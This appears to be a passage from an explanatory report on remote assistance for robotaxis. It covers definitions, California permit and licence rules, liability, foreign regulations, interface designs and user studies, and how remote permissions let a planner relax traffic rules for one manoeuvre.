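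Under the current J3016, a company can answer Smith's argument in two ways. A confusing scene does not trigger fallback, so a car waiting for advice need not have reached a minimal risk condition. Even when fallback does apply, a stop in the vehicle's own lane can count as a minimal risk condition. Smith says he has spent four years pressing for a "floor" under the definition, a minimum standard that some stops would fail, so his argument is partly about what J3016 ought to say.

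The comparison with a human driver would need more detail, because people also stop in live lanes, for example behind a delivery van or while they work out a diversion. Few would object to a robotaxi that paused for five seconds, but most human drivers would have tried something else by two minutes. Level 3 requires a particular person who is ready to take over, and a shared pool of remote assistants cannot guarantee one because all of them may be busy. A car that fell short of Level 4 for Smith's reason might therefore not meet Level 3 either.

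### What depends on the label

California's new rules show most clearly how switching between the labels "remote assistance" and "remote driving" would affect a company. The state approved them on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They apply to vehicles under test, and California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* extends the requirements for remote staff to vehicles in commercial service.

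A remote driver needs a permit from the department, which the company obtains by submitting the person's name and licence details. The person must have held a valid licence for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured someone. Anyone convicted of drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years is ineligible. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also meet federal rules on commercial licences and working hours.

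Under the rules, a remote assistant doesn't need a permit but must have a valid driving licence, training, and certification for each type of request they handle. The assistant must also be able to immobilise the vehicle and to move it as an emergency official directs. The company must explain to the department how it decides how many people to have on duty.

The rules do not specify which country must have issued a remote assistant's licence. Companies have to record the "jurisdiction of issuance", which suggests that the department expected some licences from elsewhere. This matters mainly to Waymo, because about half of its remote assistants work in two cities in the Philippines. They hold Philippine licences, and Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars drive. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers a foreign licence inadequate because the test for it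 does not cover American road rules. It also warns that foreign law may govern how data is handled abroad. The other six companies keep their remote assistants in the United States.

If California decided that suggesting a path counts as remote driving, Waymo's Philippine staff would need permits to do it. They would also have to join a programme through which the department reports changes in employees' driving records to their employers, which seems unlikely to work for records kept in Manila. Waymo already divides tasks by how much is at stake, reserving the most complex and urgent ones, including use of the 2 mph tool, for staff in the United States.

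A driving licence is only a rough guide to whether someone can do this work. Senator Markey's office reports in a footnote that Motional employs a few remote assistants who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability. A person can recognise a plastic bag on a screen without being able to press a pedal or turn a wheel, but California's rule would still exclude these assistants.

Koopman thinks the label does most harm when it affects liability. Suppose a remote assistant reports a red light as green and the car hits a cyclist. If the law treats the assistant as a driver, the cyclist can sue for negligence by showing that a reasonably careful person would have seen the red light on the screen. The assistant's employer would normally have to pay. If the law treats only the machine as the driver, the cyclist has to bring a product liability claim and prove a defect in the system. Such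 cases are slower and more expensive, and Koopman believes they favour the manufacturer. He calls the result "accountability laundering", because nobody is held responsible for a human mistake once it has passed through the software.

According to Yoshida in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, if the law named a remote driver, traffic offences, drink-driving provisions and duties to report accidents could also apply to that person, and courts could use familiar principles to hold the company responsible. A product liability claim would still be possible.

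Koopman, who says that he is not a lawyer, may overstate how much the label "remote assistance" protects a company. Negligence law also applies to people who are not driving. A signaller who directs a crane's load into a passer-by can be liable without having touched the crane, and a company can be negligent in how it trains or supervises its staff. The label probably means that the victim must prove more, because traffic law sets out what a driver should do at a red light but has no such rule for a remote assistant answering a question about one.

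Treating remote assistants as drivers could also let a company give employees a confusing screen and a few seconds for each answer, then blame them for the inevitable mistakes. Koopman warns against this too, and would have the company and the manufacturer settle between themselves who pays, so that an injured person doesn't first have to establish whether a human or the software was at fault.

### Rules in other countries

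Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car would therefore not qualify if someone in an operations centre were watching it, ready to brake, even if they never intervened. For journeys with nobody aboard who could take charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The duty falls on that organisation, whatever job titles its staff have. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before then.

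In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to prohibit remote driving from abroad until international agreements make enforcement possible. A British court can do little about a dangerous remote driver in another country. The advice concerned only driving, so a company that called its overseas staff assistants would fall outside it, and much would again depend on the tests used to distinguish driving from assistance.

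Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a "technical supervisor", whose role resembles that of a remote assistant. The supervisor is a natural person who can deactivate an autonomous vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it. When the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose manoeuvres and supply the data the supervisor needs to judge them. It must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and refuse to carry it out if it would endanger anyone. German law thus requires what American companies describe as a design feature. A separate ordinance, in force since December 2025 for a five-year trial period, covers remote driving.

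A French ordinance and decree of 2021 allow "remote intervention", in which an authorised person outside the vehicle instructs it to carry out, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, or confirms one that the system has proposed. This is broader than J3016's "information or advice", because an instruction to interrupt a manoeuvre implies some power over a moving vehicle.

China has been more willing to accept remote operators who can take over the driving. The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025) reported that Baidu's robotaxis launched with remote operators able to take control if necessary. The Ministry of Transport's trial guidelines of December 2023 allow fully automated taxis to run with remote safety officers instead of someone aboard, if the city government agrees, and set a minimum ratio of officers to vehicles. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations make the owner or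 manager of a driverless car liable for a crash that is the car's fault, so the victim does not have to find out what a remote officer did. The owner or manager can recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) defines a "remote intervention operator", who must not drive the vehicle. The new UN regulation, still in its objection period, also covers vehicle approval and leaves licences, traffic offences and liability to each country. A 2022 amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic lets an automated system satisfy the treaty's requirement that every vehicle have a driver, provided the system complies with national law. Neither the UN regulation nor the amendment settles who pays when a remote assistant in one country gives a wrong answer to a car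 in another.

### Federal standards in the United States

In the United States, the states traditionally regulate drivers and the federal government regulates vehicle design, and remote assistance doesn't fit well into either category. Senator Markey's office found "a patchwork of safety practices" with no federal standards for remote operations. It called on policymakers to make sure these operations meet clear safety benchmarks before companies expand further. It also thought requirements should be stricter for vehicles with nobody aboard than for those with a human backup behind the wheel.

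Zoox operates under an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the first of its kind for a domestic manufacturer. According to Zoox's letter, the exemption expressly permits its remote assistance and sets requirements on training and reporting. NHTSA can therefore set such conditions, but these apply only to Zoox.

Federal activity since the senator's inquiry has mostly concerned how the vehicles behave. In July 2026 the Trump administration was developing new safety requirements for that behavior in response to road mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The same month, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Supporters say it would set national standards to keep driverless vehicles from impeding emergency operations,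 according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Such standards could indirectly affect remote staff, since a fire crew blocked by a robotaxi needs someone who can move it.

NHTSA also asked for comments on an updated framework for automated vehicles. The National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), which represents city transport departments and transit agencies, sent its recommendations in September 2026. NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) calls for safe and accessible deployment in urban areas and attention to the needs of first responders.

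## How a request becomes a manoeuvre

A robotaxi is on a city street with one lane each way and a solid centre line. It stops behind a delivery truck that is stationary with its hazard lights flashing. The ADS has detected the truck but cannot determine whether it is parked or waiting in a queue. If the truck is parked, the robotaxi can pass only by crossing the solid line. A human driver would check for oncoming cars and go round, probably within half a minute. The ADS instead requests remote assistance.

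### From trigger to log

The trigger for a request might be a time limit on standing behind a stationary vehicle, or the planner's failure to find a permitted path. The companies' letters to Senator Markey give examples of triggers but no thresholds. *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) presents a touchscreen design for remote assistants, which assumes that the ADS can usually recognise why it is stuck. The software would match the reason to a short list of commands, such as "Bypass from Left" for an obstacle in the lane. In some cases, the ADS may detect a truck ahead but be unable to tell whether it is parked or queuing. The design allows for such cases with a second tab that lists every command.

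At Motional, the request includes a description of the situation and a plan that the ADS proposes. The remote assistant can approve or change this plan instead of having to work out what to do from an unexplained picture.

While the vehicle waits, the ADS keeps monitoring the road and looking for a way forward. If the truck's driver comes back after ten seconds and pulls away, the ADS drives on and the request lapses unanswered. Most of Waymo's requests end this way.

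How many requests lapse depends partly on when the ADS sends them. Suppose a remote assistant takes 15 seconds to answer and half of all stopped trucks drive off within 30 seconds. An ADS that sends its request at once never waits more than 15 seconds, but half or nearly half of its requests turn out to be unnecessary. An ADS that waits 30 seconds before asking sends half as many requests, but each vehicle that does need help blocks the lane for 45 seconds. Waymo's high share of lapsed requests is consistent with sending them early.

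Software then assigns the request to a person. Waymo's system sends it only to someone certified for that type of request, and remote assistants cannot access the system that enforces this. Checking whether a car is clean takes less training than suggesting a path. More people can probably take a request labelled "is this vehicle parked?" than one labelled "find a way round", so the label the software chooses for the truck could affect how long the robotaxi stands there. Tener and Lanir imagine a queue that also takes account of urgency, vehicle type and the remote assistant's alertness, as measured by physiological sensors.

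The remote assistant who accepts the request has usually never seen this street. Waymo provides live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the ADS has detected. The assistant can also rewind the video, which is useful here because it may show the truck's driver getting out with a parcel. Zoox's staff can also hear what the vehicle's microphones pick up and see what the ADS intends to do next. Motional gives its staff data from the exterior sensors only, with no view or sound from the cabin.

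Tener and Lanir showed their design to 14 specialists, most of whom had operated vehicles remotely. Several wanted a view in every direction. Three warned that the video attracts so much attention that people could miss a warning at the edge of the screen. One praised the display of recent traffic signs because a remote assistant arrives "from nowhere". The prototype's main view shows the vehicle and its surroundings from outside. The same specialist doubted that sensors could produce this view, because lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, has a limited range and cannot detect what is behind an object. When the vehicle is behind a tall truck, both the ADS and the remote assistant may lack a good view of the road ahead.

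The answer returns to the vehicle as data, and the ADS compares it with what its sensors detect at that moment. May Mobility's software also blocks commands that have expired. This matters if the truck has moved since the remote assistant looked at it. *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023) builds the onboard check into a loop. The vehicle carries out the answer if it is valid. Otherwise, the software generates new options and sends them to the person.

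The ADS then turns the guidance into steering and speed. It waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic, pulls out, passes the truck and returns to its lane. Waymo's remote assistants go back to the common pool once the ADS proceeds. Tener and Lanir think the remote assistant has to watch until the vehicle is clear, so they are unsure whether giving commands saves time over remote driving. If no answer works, Motional leaves the vehicle in its minimal risk condition and may send someone to it.

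Finally, the company stores a record of the session. Aurora starts recording when a remote assistant opens the software, and links the session to that person's user ID. May Mobility adds every suggestion to the vehicle's log and records its assistants' screens, although it does not keep the raw sensor stream after the session. An investigator could therefore see roughly what the assistant saw, but might not be able to view the same moment from another camera. Tesla audits a selection of sessions each week.

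### Confirming a fact

How much the remote assistant decides varies widely between requests. They decide least when they only answer a question, which Waymo says is the main way its vehicles and staff communicate. In Waymo's example, cones stand in an unusual pattern and the remote assistant confirms which lane they close.

The question could be whether the truck is parked. The remote assistant rewinds the video, sees the driver carrying boxes into a shop, and answers yes. The planner can now treat the truck as an obstacle to pass instead of traffic to follow. The ADS still chooses the path, the speed and the gap.

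The remote assistant has to understand only one thing, but may need to look at the surrounding scene to do so. A truck with its hazard lights on could be parked, or it could be at the end of a queue for a red light. The answer gets the robotaxi moving only if the ADS then has a permitted manoeuvre. It could go round a parked truck if the centre line is broken, but might stay where it is if the line is solid.

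According to *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper about driverless vehicles that stop in bad places, guidance needs a formal structure that an ADS can interpret without ambiguity. Even a word like "parked" is ambiguous, because the driver could be back in a minute or gone for the day. The question "Will this truck move within a minute?" is closer to what the planner needs, but the remote assistant can only guess at the answer.

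### Correcting what the vehicle perceives

In perception modification, the remote assistant edits the vehicle's internal model of the scene. In Tener and Lanir's prototype, the assistant selects an object and labels it "free space", "static object" or "dynamic object". The planner then calculates a path as though the sensors had produced the corrected scene.

This takes more judgement than answering a question, because the person may have to find the mistake first. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues say in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) that the remote assistant needs the raw sensor data, the vehicle's model of its surroundings and information about its plans. The assistant must compare these to see that an "object" in the model is, say, a patch of heavy rain. Correcting false detections of this kind is the typical use.

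If the ADS has classified the delivery truck as a dynamic object because it is a vehicle in a traffic lane, the remote assistant changes the label to "static object", and the planner stops waiting for the truck to move. If sunlight reflecting off the truck has produced a false obstacle in the oncoming lane, the remote assistant marks that area as free space so that the planner can use it to pass the truck.

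Brecht and colleagues do not specify how long a correction should last. If the truck's driver returns and drives off, a "static" label that still applies could lead the robotaxi to pull out beside a moving truck. The label should lapse as soon as the sensors detect the truck moving. Marking an object as free space is riskier because it removes the object from the model that the ADS may use for its onboard check.

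### Choosing or approving a plan

In collaborative planning, the ADS proposes and the person chooses. Majstorović and Diermeyer's version works as follows.

1. The software adds the obstacle to a temporary copy of the map and widens the area in which the planner may search, for instance by including parking spaces or the far side of a solid line.
2. It searches the map for up to three routes and gives each a cost.
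3. A second planner turns each route into a path that a car can follow, since a car cannot move sideways.
4. The remote assistant sees the paths in a three-dimensional scene. The cheapest is green, and icons show which of the vehicle's normal limits each path would exceed.
5. The remote assistant picks a path, and the vehicle checks it and drives it. The normal map and limits then apply again.

The cost of each stretch of road is *w*₁*d* + *w*₂/*p*, where *d* is its length, *p* is a score for how acceptable it is to drive there, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the balance between the two. In the simulation, parking areas scored higher than pavements, and crossing a solid line scored lowest.

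In the truck example, one path might run for 40 metres through an empty parking bay and score 4, while another runs for 30 metres across the solid line and scores 1. If each path is treated as a single stretch, with *w*₁ set to 1 and *w*₂ to 40, the parking bay path comes to 40 + 10 = 50 and the solid line path to 30 + 40 = 70. The parking bay path has the lower total, so it appears in green even though it is longer. The remote assistant may still choose the other path after noticing that the truck's driver is stacking boxes in the bay.

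Under this scheme the person is responsible for whether the exception is legal, and the vehicle for driving safely. The person therefore has to understand the traffic rule and the scene, but not the car's turning circle. The method is typically used for roadworks and blocked lanes. Motional's single proposed plan is a simpler form of it. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) reports that staff at Argo AI, which has since closed, could only authorise actions that the ADS had recommended.

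A command such as "Bypass from Left" also belongs here if the software offers it, but its meaning has to be exact. Five of Tener and Lanir's specialists wanted changes to "Progress Slowly", and one could not tell whether the vehicle would move a fixed distance or creep forward and stop.

A remote assistant can choose quickly only when the list includes a good option. If the ADS offers only waiting or taking another street, the truck still blocks the robotaxi's path. Four of the specialists rejected a U-turn at a busy junction because it would not get the vehicle through.

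### Placing waypoints or drawing a path

The person decides the most when they create the path themselves, by clicking a series of points on a map or camera view or by dragging a line with the mouse. The ADS then fits a drivable trajectory to the points or line.

To get round the truck, the remote assistant might place one point to the left of the truck's rear corner, two more alongside it in the oncoming lane, and a last one back in the robotaxi's own lane. The assistant has to judge the car's width, how sharply it can turn, and how much room to leave in case the truck's door opens. Waymo tests applicants for spatial recognition as well as colour blindness.

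Drawing a path is most useful when the planner has not found a suitable one. Waymo's remote assistants propose a path only in the most complex situations, such as when a car had to use a private driveway to let a truck through.

The method has two drawbacks. If the paths are short, the vehicle stops at the end of each one until the next arrives, which Brecht and colleagues describe as stop-and-go driving. A path can also go out of date. One of Tener and Lanir's specialists objected that the remote assistant has to "create something static in a dynamic world". If a van stops in the oncoming lane after the assistant has drawn the path, the ADS can wait for it to leave, but someone may have to draw a new path if it doesn't.

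Bogdoll and colleagues rank these methods differently, by how capable the ADS has to be. Authorising an option ranks highest because the ADS must first work out the options. Waypoints come next, followed by interpreting objects or gestures. A company could therefore give its remote assistants less to decide as its planner improves, even if the number of requests stayed the same.

### What the companies use

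The table draws on the letters to Senator Markey, Waymo's public account of its system, and Bogdoll and colleagues' descriptions of older versions of the Zoox and Aurora systems. A dash means these sources do not mention the method, though the company may still use it.

| Company | Confirming a fact | Correcting perception | Choosing or approving a plan | Waypoints or path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
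| Waymo | Yes | Partly, by indicating closed lanes | Confirms some choices | Yes |
| Zoox | Assesses the scene | Labelled objects in an older version | – | Yes |
| Motional | Provides context | – | Yes | Yes |
| May Mobility | – | – | Yes | Suggests routes |
| Aurora | Information or advice, type not specified | Planned in an older version | – | Planned in an older version |
| Nuro | "Structured input", type not specified | – | – | – |
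| Tesla | Advice, type not specified | – | – | Yes, and short nudges |

The companies differ most clearly in who makes the first proposal. A Motional vehicle behind the delivery truck would probably send a plan for approval. A Waymo vehicle might send a question about the truck, and a person would propose a path only if the answer was not enough. Tesla's staff can change the vehicle's path themselves. Aurora's trucks work mainly on long-distance routes, so its remote assistants may have little use for a tool that gets a vehicle round a double-parked truck. The example in Aurora's letter is an unusual road closure.

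### The Munich evaluation

Brecht and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, compared six ways for a person to help a vehicle remotely. Perception modification, collaborative planning and waypoint guidance were forms of remote assistance. The other three were forms of remote driving. In direct control, the person steers and brakes. Shared control adds software that corrects dangerous inputs. In trajectory guidance, the person defines a trajectory and the vehicle follows it.

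To choose realistic problems, the researchers used an analysis of 2,629 disengagements, occasions when an ADS under test stopped driving, in California from December 2020 to November 2021. Object detection accounted for 708 of them and path planning for 669, so the vehicles needed help with each about equally often. Those vehicles are now several years out of date, and the proportions have probably changed.

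Eight experts from universities and industry attended a workshop. For each of five scenarios, they read a description, watched a simulated video, and spent 20 minutes rating every method from 1 to 5 on five measures. These were the time needed, the risk from a human mistake, robustness to a poor connection, mental demand, and controllability, meaning how well the person could judge a situation and respond to it. The experts then discussed the scenario and ranked the methods. The table gives the rankings, with 1 as the best.

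| Scenario | Perception modification | Collaborative planning | Waypoint guidance | Shared control | Direct control | Trajectory guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object in bad weather | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Unmapped roadworks | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Badly parked car at a junction | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Double-parked vehicle, solid line | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Left turn across traffic | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

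The double-parked vehicle poses almost the same problem as the delivery truck. Collaborative planning and perception modification tied for first place in this scenario. Perception modification is a surprising choice, since the ADS had no trouble detecting the vehicle, but the experts may have been thinking of versions that also let the person edit the map or the drivable area.

Perception modification came last for the unmapped roadworks and for the left turn. In the left turn, the ADS was failing to use a gap in the traffic. Half of the experts thought that perception modification could not solve this at all, because they could not see what the remote assistant would correct. They preferred to have a person drive.

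On average across the scenarios, remote assistance ranked better than remote driving on every measure except controllability. Perception modification ranked first for time, mental demand and robustness to a poor connection, but last for controllability. Collaborative planning carried the lowest risk from human mistakes. Shared control still came first in the overall vote because the experts thought it would work in the widest range of situations. Brecht and colleagues recommend combining it with collaborative planning and perception modification, and leaving out waypoints.

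These rankings are the opinions of eight experts who saw the methods only as diagrams. Nobody in the workshop guided a vehicle, and the experts may have pictured different versions of each method. They also assumed that direct control and trajectory guidance had no collision avoidance, which must have counted against both. The rankings do not measure how quickly or safely a vehicle gets past a truck with each method, but they are a good source of hypotheses, particularly about which method suits which problem.

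### User studies from 2025

In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 participants used three of the methods to guide simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks. They chose one of the paths on offer, clicked waypoints, or drew a path with the mouse. The paper calls drawing "trajectory guidance", but the vehicle controlled its own speed, so drawing was closer to remote assistance than the Munich method of that name is. Each person handled 30 requests, in batches of one to four, with 120 seconds per batch.

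| Measure | Choosing a path | Waypoints | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (20-point scale, lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability (out of 100, higher is better) | 82 | 65 | 58 |

Participants also resolved the fewest requests when drawing, and the gap was much wider when four vehicles needed help at once. Most preferred choosing a path. According to the paper's abstract, choosing a path led to lower satisfaction, but in the results section the other two methods scored worse, on a scale where lower is better. The abstract's claim is probably a misreading of the scale.

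The design of the test favoured choosing a path. At the normal zoom level, getting a vehicle through took at least three inputs by choosing a path, seven by setting waypoints and ten by drawing. Vehicles also stayed closer to the middle of the lane when people chose a path, as would be expected if the software draws its paths along the lanes. The researchers assumed that the ADS could still plan a usable path and lacked only permission or confidence. That assumption fits the delivery truck, but it excludes the cases in which drawing would be most useful.

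The participants were 18 to 28 years old, had no experience of the work, and played video games for an average of 13 hours a week. The simulation had no communication delay. Trained staff might find drawing easier, though they would still need more clicks. Even so, the study's results from people performing the task support the Munich experts' preference for collaborative planning over waypoints.

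Tener and Lanir's study had more experienced participants but a less realistic test. Twelve of the 14 specialists had extensive experience of operating ground vehicles remotely, many of them in the army and using a steering wheel and pedals. The specialists clicked through a prototype of 175 still screens, which covered a police roadblock, a busy junction and a static obstacle. All but one thought high-level commands were a realistic and desirable way to guide a vehicle. One of them estimated that commands would work in seven cases out of ten and that the rest would need manual driving.

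They gave the prototype an overall usability score of 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), which is about average for the questionnaire. Information quality scored 3.5, somewhat worse than the average of 3.0. At the busy junction, four of them wanted a steering wheel and pedals so that they could change course if, for example, a motorcycle appeared. This agrees with the Munich ranking for the left turn. Because nothing on the screens moved by itself, the study could not measure how long a command takes or how often people choose the wrong one.

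Brecht and colleagues' experts ranked perception modification first more often than any other method, but it is one of the least tested. Neither study compared it with the other methods. Brecht and colleagues cite one earlier experiment, in which it imposed less mental load than direct control.

### AI models as remote assistants

An AI model can help the vehicle interpret what the remote assistant means. *Image Segmentation with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how an assistant could draw a line round an obstacle and say that the path is safe, or circle a group of people and ask what they are doing. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, would connect the words to places in the scene. The assistant helping the vehicle behind the delivery truck could then say "go round once the man with the trolley has crossed". This is easier than placing points,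 but ordinary speech is more ambiguous than fixed commands, and the model has to identify the right man and the right moment.

A model can also advise the person. Tener and Lanir's design depends on an AI agent that recognises the problem and suggests commands. They had not built this agent, and plan to have a hidden human play its part in their next experiment. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes a teleoperation assistant for whole fleets that works with vectorized messages, which normally means scenes coded as points and lines instead of video. In visual question answering, a model answers written questions about images. *LAVQA* (2025) applies this method to vehicles that share decisions with a human, and takes latency into account.

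The same technique could answer a vehicle's question without a person. Given a clear image of the truck, a current model could probably say whether it is parked, and faster than someone who has to open the request and look around. This would not be remote assistance under SAE International's definition, which requires a remotely located human. A model running on board would be part of the ADS. If the model ran in a data centre, the vehicle would still depend on outside help, but a company that counted only the requests its staff answered could report a sharp fall in requests.

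Replacing the person makes sense only if the model does well on the scenes that the ADS could not resolve. A model trained on images similar to the ADS's may fail on the same scenes, and testing it on ordinary traffic would not reveal this. Companies already have suitable test material. Waymo, for example, trains its remote assistants on recordings of real events, and could give the same recordings to a model and to experienced staff to compare their mistakes and speed. In the delivery truck example, the important mistake would be to report a truck waiting in traffic as parked, because the robotaxi might then pull into the oncoming lane and have no space to return to.

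## How guidance extends where a vehicle can go

When a remote assistant confirms that the delivery truck is parked and the robotaxi goes round it, remote help has widened the range of situations the vehicle can get through. Engineers often describe remote help as a way to extend the operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS, but that is not quite right here, because the street, the weather and the time of day have not changed and were already within the ODD.

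### Three sets of situations

The declared ODD covers every situation that can arise under the conditions the manufacturer has named, including some that the ADS cannot handle. Remote assistance lets the ADS resolve some situations that it could not resolve alone, provided the advice is good.

The table gives examples for an imaginary robotaxi whose ODD is public city streets in dry or rainy weather.

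| Situation | Within the ODD? | ADS alone | ADS with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked truck, broken centre line | Yes | Gets past | Gets past |
| Parked truck, solid centre line | Yes | Waits | Gets past |
| Fallen tree across a one-way street, cars behind | Yes | Waits | Waits |
| Narrow street where only a private driveway offers room | The driveway is outside | Waits | Gets past |
| Street under packed snow | No | Stops | Still cannot drive safely |

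Even with advice, the vehicle cannot handle some situations within its ODD, though advice occasionally takes it outside the ODD. The sets also change independently. Better software adds situations to *A*, as probably happened with many of the stationary obstacles that once dominated Motional's remote interactions, while the ODD changes only when the manufacturer redefines it. A car whose ODD ends at sunset may drive well at dusk, but the manufacturer has not designed it to do so and may have no evidence that it will.

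### The argument for extension and its premises

The case for remote assistance rests on four premises.

1. The vehicle can carry out the manoeuvre safely.
2. It lacks only a fact, an interpretation or a permission.
3. A remote person can supply what is missing.
4. The ADS can still monitor the result, and can stop or change course if necessary.

The argument depends on all four conditions being true. When they are, a few seconds of human attention can get a stuck vehicle driving normally again.

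Suppose the delivery truck is standing on packed snow and the robotaxi's software cannot control a skid. The remote assistant correctly answers that the truck is parked, but the robotaxi cannot carry out the manoeuvre to get around it. It pulls out, loses its grip and slides into the truck.

A left turn across busy traffic can fail for a different reason. The car can make the turn, but its software keeps missing usable gaps. A remote assistant's answer of "go" is right for perhaps a second, and the next gap needs a new judgement. The ADS lacks the ability to judge gaps continuously, which is part of driving. The experts in the Munich workshop preferred that a person drive in this case.

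Sometimes only one fact is missing, but the remote assistant cannot find it out. If the truck is tall and the street bends, the robotaxi's cameras may show little except the truck's rear doors. Someone on the pavement could see at once whether there is a queue ahead of the truck, but the remote assistant can only guess or advise the vehicle to wait.

The ADS can also lose the ability to monitor the result. For example, it may detect a low object in its lane that the remote assistant takes for an empty bag and marks as free space. If the bag contains a block of concrete, the car may drive into it even though its sensors still detect it. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) warns that a remote assistant's input can lead the system to ignore something it had detected.

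Shi and colleagues divide a driving system's work into sensing, planning and acting, and classify remote input by the stage at which the vehicle processes it. They call input to sensing or planning remote assistance, and input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators remote driving.

This division also helps explain why a permission is usually safer than a correction. A wrong correction introduces an error at the sensing stage, which can carry into every later step, including the collision check. Permission to cross a line enters at the planning stage and doesn't change the ADS's model of its surroundings, so even if the permission is unwise, the ADS can still detect an oncoming car and wait.

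### Relaxing one rule

A planner compares many possible trajectories and chooses the one with the lowest cost. A simple cost function might be *C* = *aT* + *bD*, where *T* is travel time, *D* is discomfort from braking and swerving, and *a* and *b* set how much each matters. The planner considers only trajectories that meet its hard rules, such as keeping clear of objects and not crossing a solid line. Behind the delivery truck, every trajectory that makes progress either hits the truck or crosses the line, so the vehicle has to wait, however long the delay.

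An engineer could replace the hard rule against crossing the line with a penalty. If the penalty is 1 for each second of waiting and 60 for crossing the line, the car will cross whenever it expects to wait more than a minute. That may be reasonable behind a stopped delivery truck, but the car would also cross to pass a queue at a long red light. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) object in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that such weights depend heavily on the scenario and are hard to tune.

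Their planner ranks the rules instead. It compares two trajectories on the highest rule and moves to the next only if they tie, much as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then second. Collision avoidance is the highest rule, so saving time can't make up for a crash. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane and the planner has five candidate trajectories. One causes a collision and ranks last. Of the collision-free trajectories, the one that makes the most progress never returns to its lane. The best one passes the vehicle and then returns.

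To compare violations, a planner also has to measure them. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car that reaches one metre into the left lane can receive a violation score of 1 for the rule to stay in its lane. A small incursion then counts as a lesser violation than a large one.

*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner that ranks six rules for ordinary roads, and their order determines whether a blocked car passes or waits. The first rule is to avoid collisions, with a zone of 10 by 4 metres around each other vehicle. The rest, in order, are to avoid crossing a solid line, avoid crossing a dashed line, line up with the lane, stay above a minimum speed and stay below a maximum speed. In one scenario, the planner crossed the dashed line to overtake. In another, it stopped the car because staying in lane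 ranks above keeping up speed.

All of these planners can break a lower-ranked rule without a person's approval. A company could therefore rank making progress above not crossing a solid line, and let its cars pass parked trucks unaided. But the ranking doesn't help a car determine whether a truck is parked, and a car that mistook a truck waiting in a queue for a parked one would also cross the line. If the company instead keeps the line as a hard rule that a person can lift for one occasion, that person can check both whether the truck is parked and whether the car should cross.

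A well-designed exception is narrow. It might allow the robotaxi to cross this line beside this truck within the next minute, while every other rule stays in force. Suppose going round the truck means driving 40 metres at 5 metres per second, which takes eight seconds. An oncoming car at 30 mph covers about 107 metres in that time. Together the two vehicles cover nearly 150 metres, so the ADS needs that much clear road, plus a margin, before it pulls out. If it can detect traffic only 60 metres past the truck, it should stay where it is, even with permission to cross.

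### Changing the ODD for one manoeuvre

Majstorović and Diermeyer treat exceptions of this kind as temporary changes to the ODD. Under their nominal ODD, the vehicle can drive only on regular roads. An expanded ODD, which the developers define in advance, adds areas such as bus driveways, car parks, pavements and unpaved ground, and allows the vehicle to cross a solid line.

When the vehicle cannot continue within the nominal ODD, it disengages its automated driving, contacts the control centre and searches for paths within the expanded ODD. The remote assistant chooses one of these paths and, in doing so, accepts the ODD changes it requires. The vehicle can still make a minimal risk manoeuvre at any point and request help again.

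The remote assistant can authorise changes to the kind of road or surface, the traffic rules and the permitted zones, but the conditions concerning objects, weather and connectivity stay the same. This division is sensible because a person's permission cannot change conditions such as fog. The categories are not fully independent, though, because a change of surface also changes the objects that the car's software has to handle. For example, a car that moves from the road to the pavement will meet pushchairs, café tables and people stepping out of doorways.

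Oddly, the scoring formula can rank a stretch of road higher because it needs more exceptions. Each exception has a preference value, and the formula adds the values for each stretch, with a higher sum improving its ranking. If a parking area is worth 4 and crossing a solid line is worth 1, a stretch that needs both scores 5 and ranks above an equally long stretch that needs only the parking area. This works against Majstorović and Diermeyer's own suggestion that the recommended path could depend on the number of ODD changes. A separate penalty for each exception would avoid the problem.

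The researchers tested the method only in simulation, on what they call "relatively straightforward scenarios". In one test with a full set of automated driving software, the planner found a path round a stationary obstacle that required two ODD changes. They left studies with human participants for later. The tests show that software can generate and label such paths, but not how well people judge the exceptions or how safely a real car would drive on a pavement.

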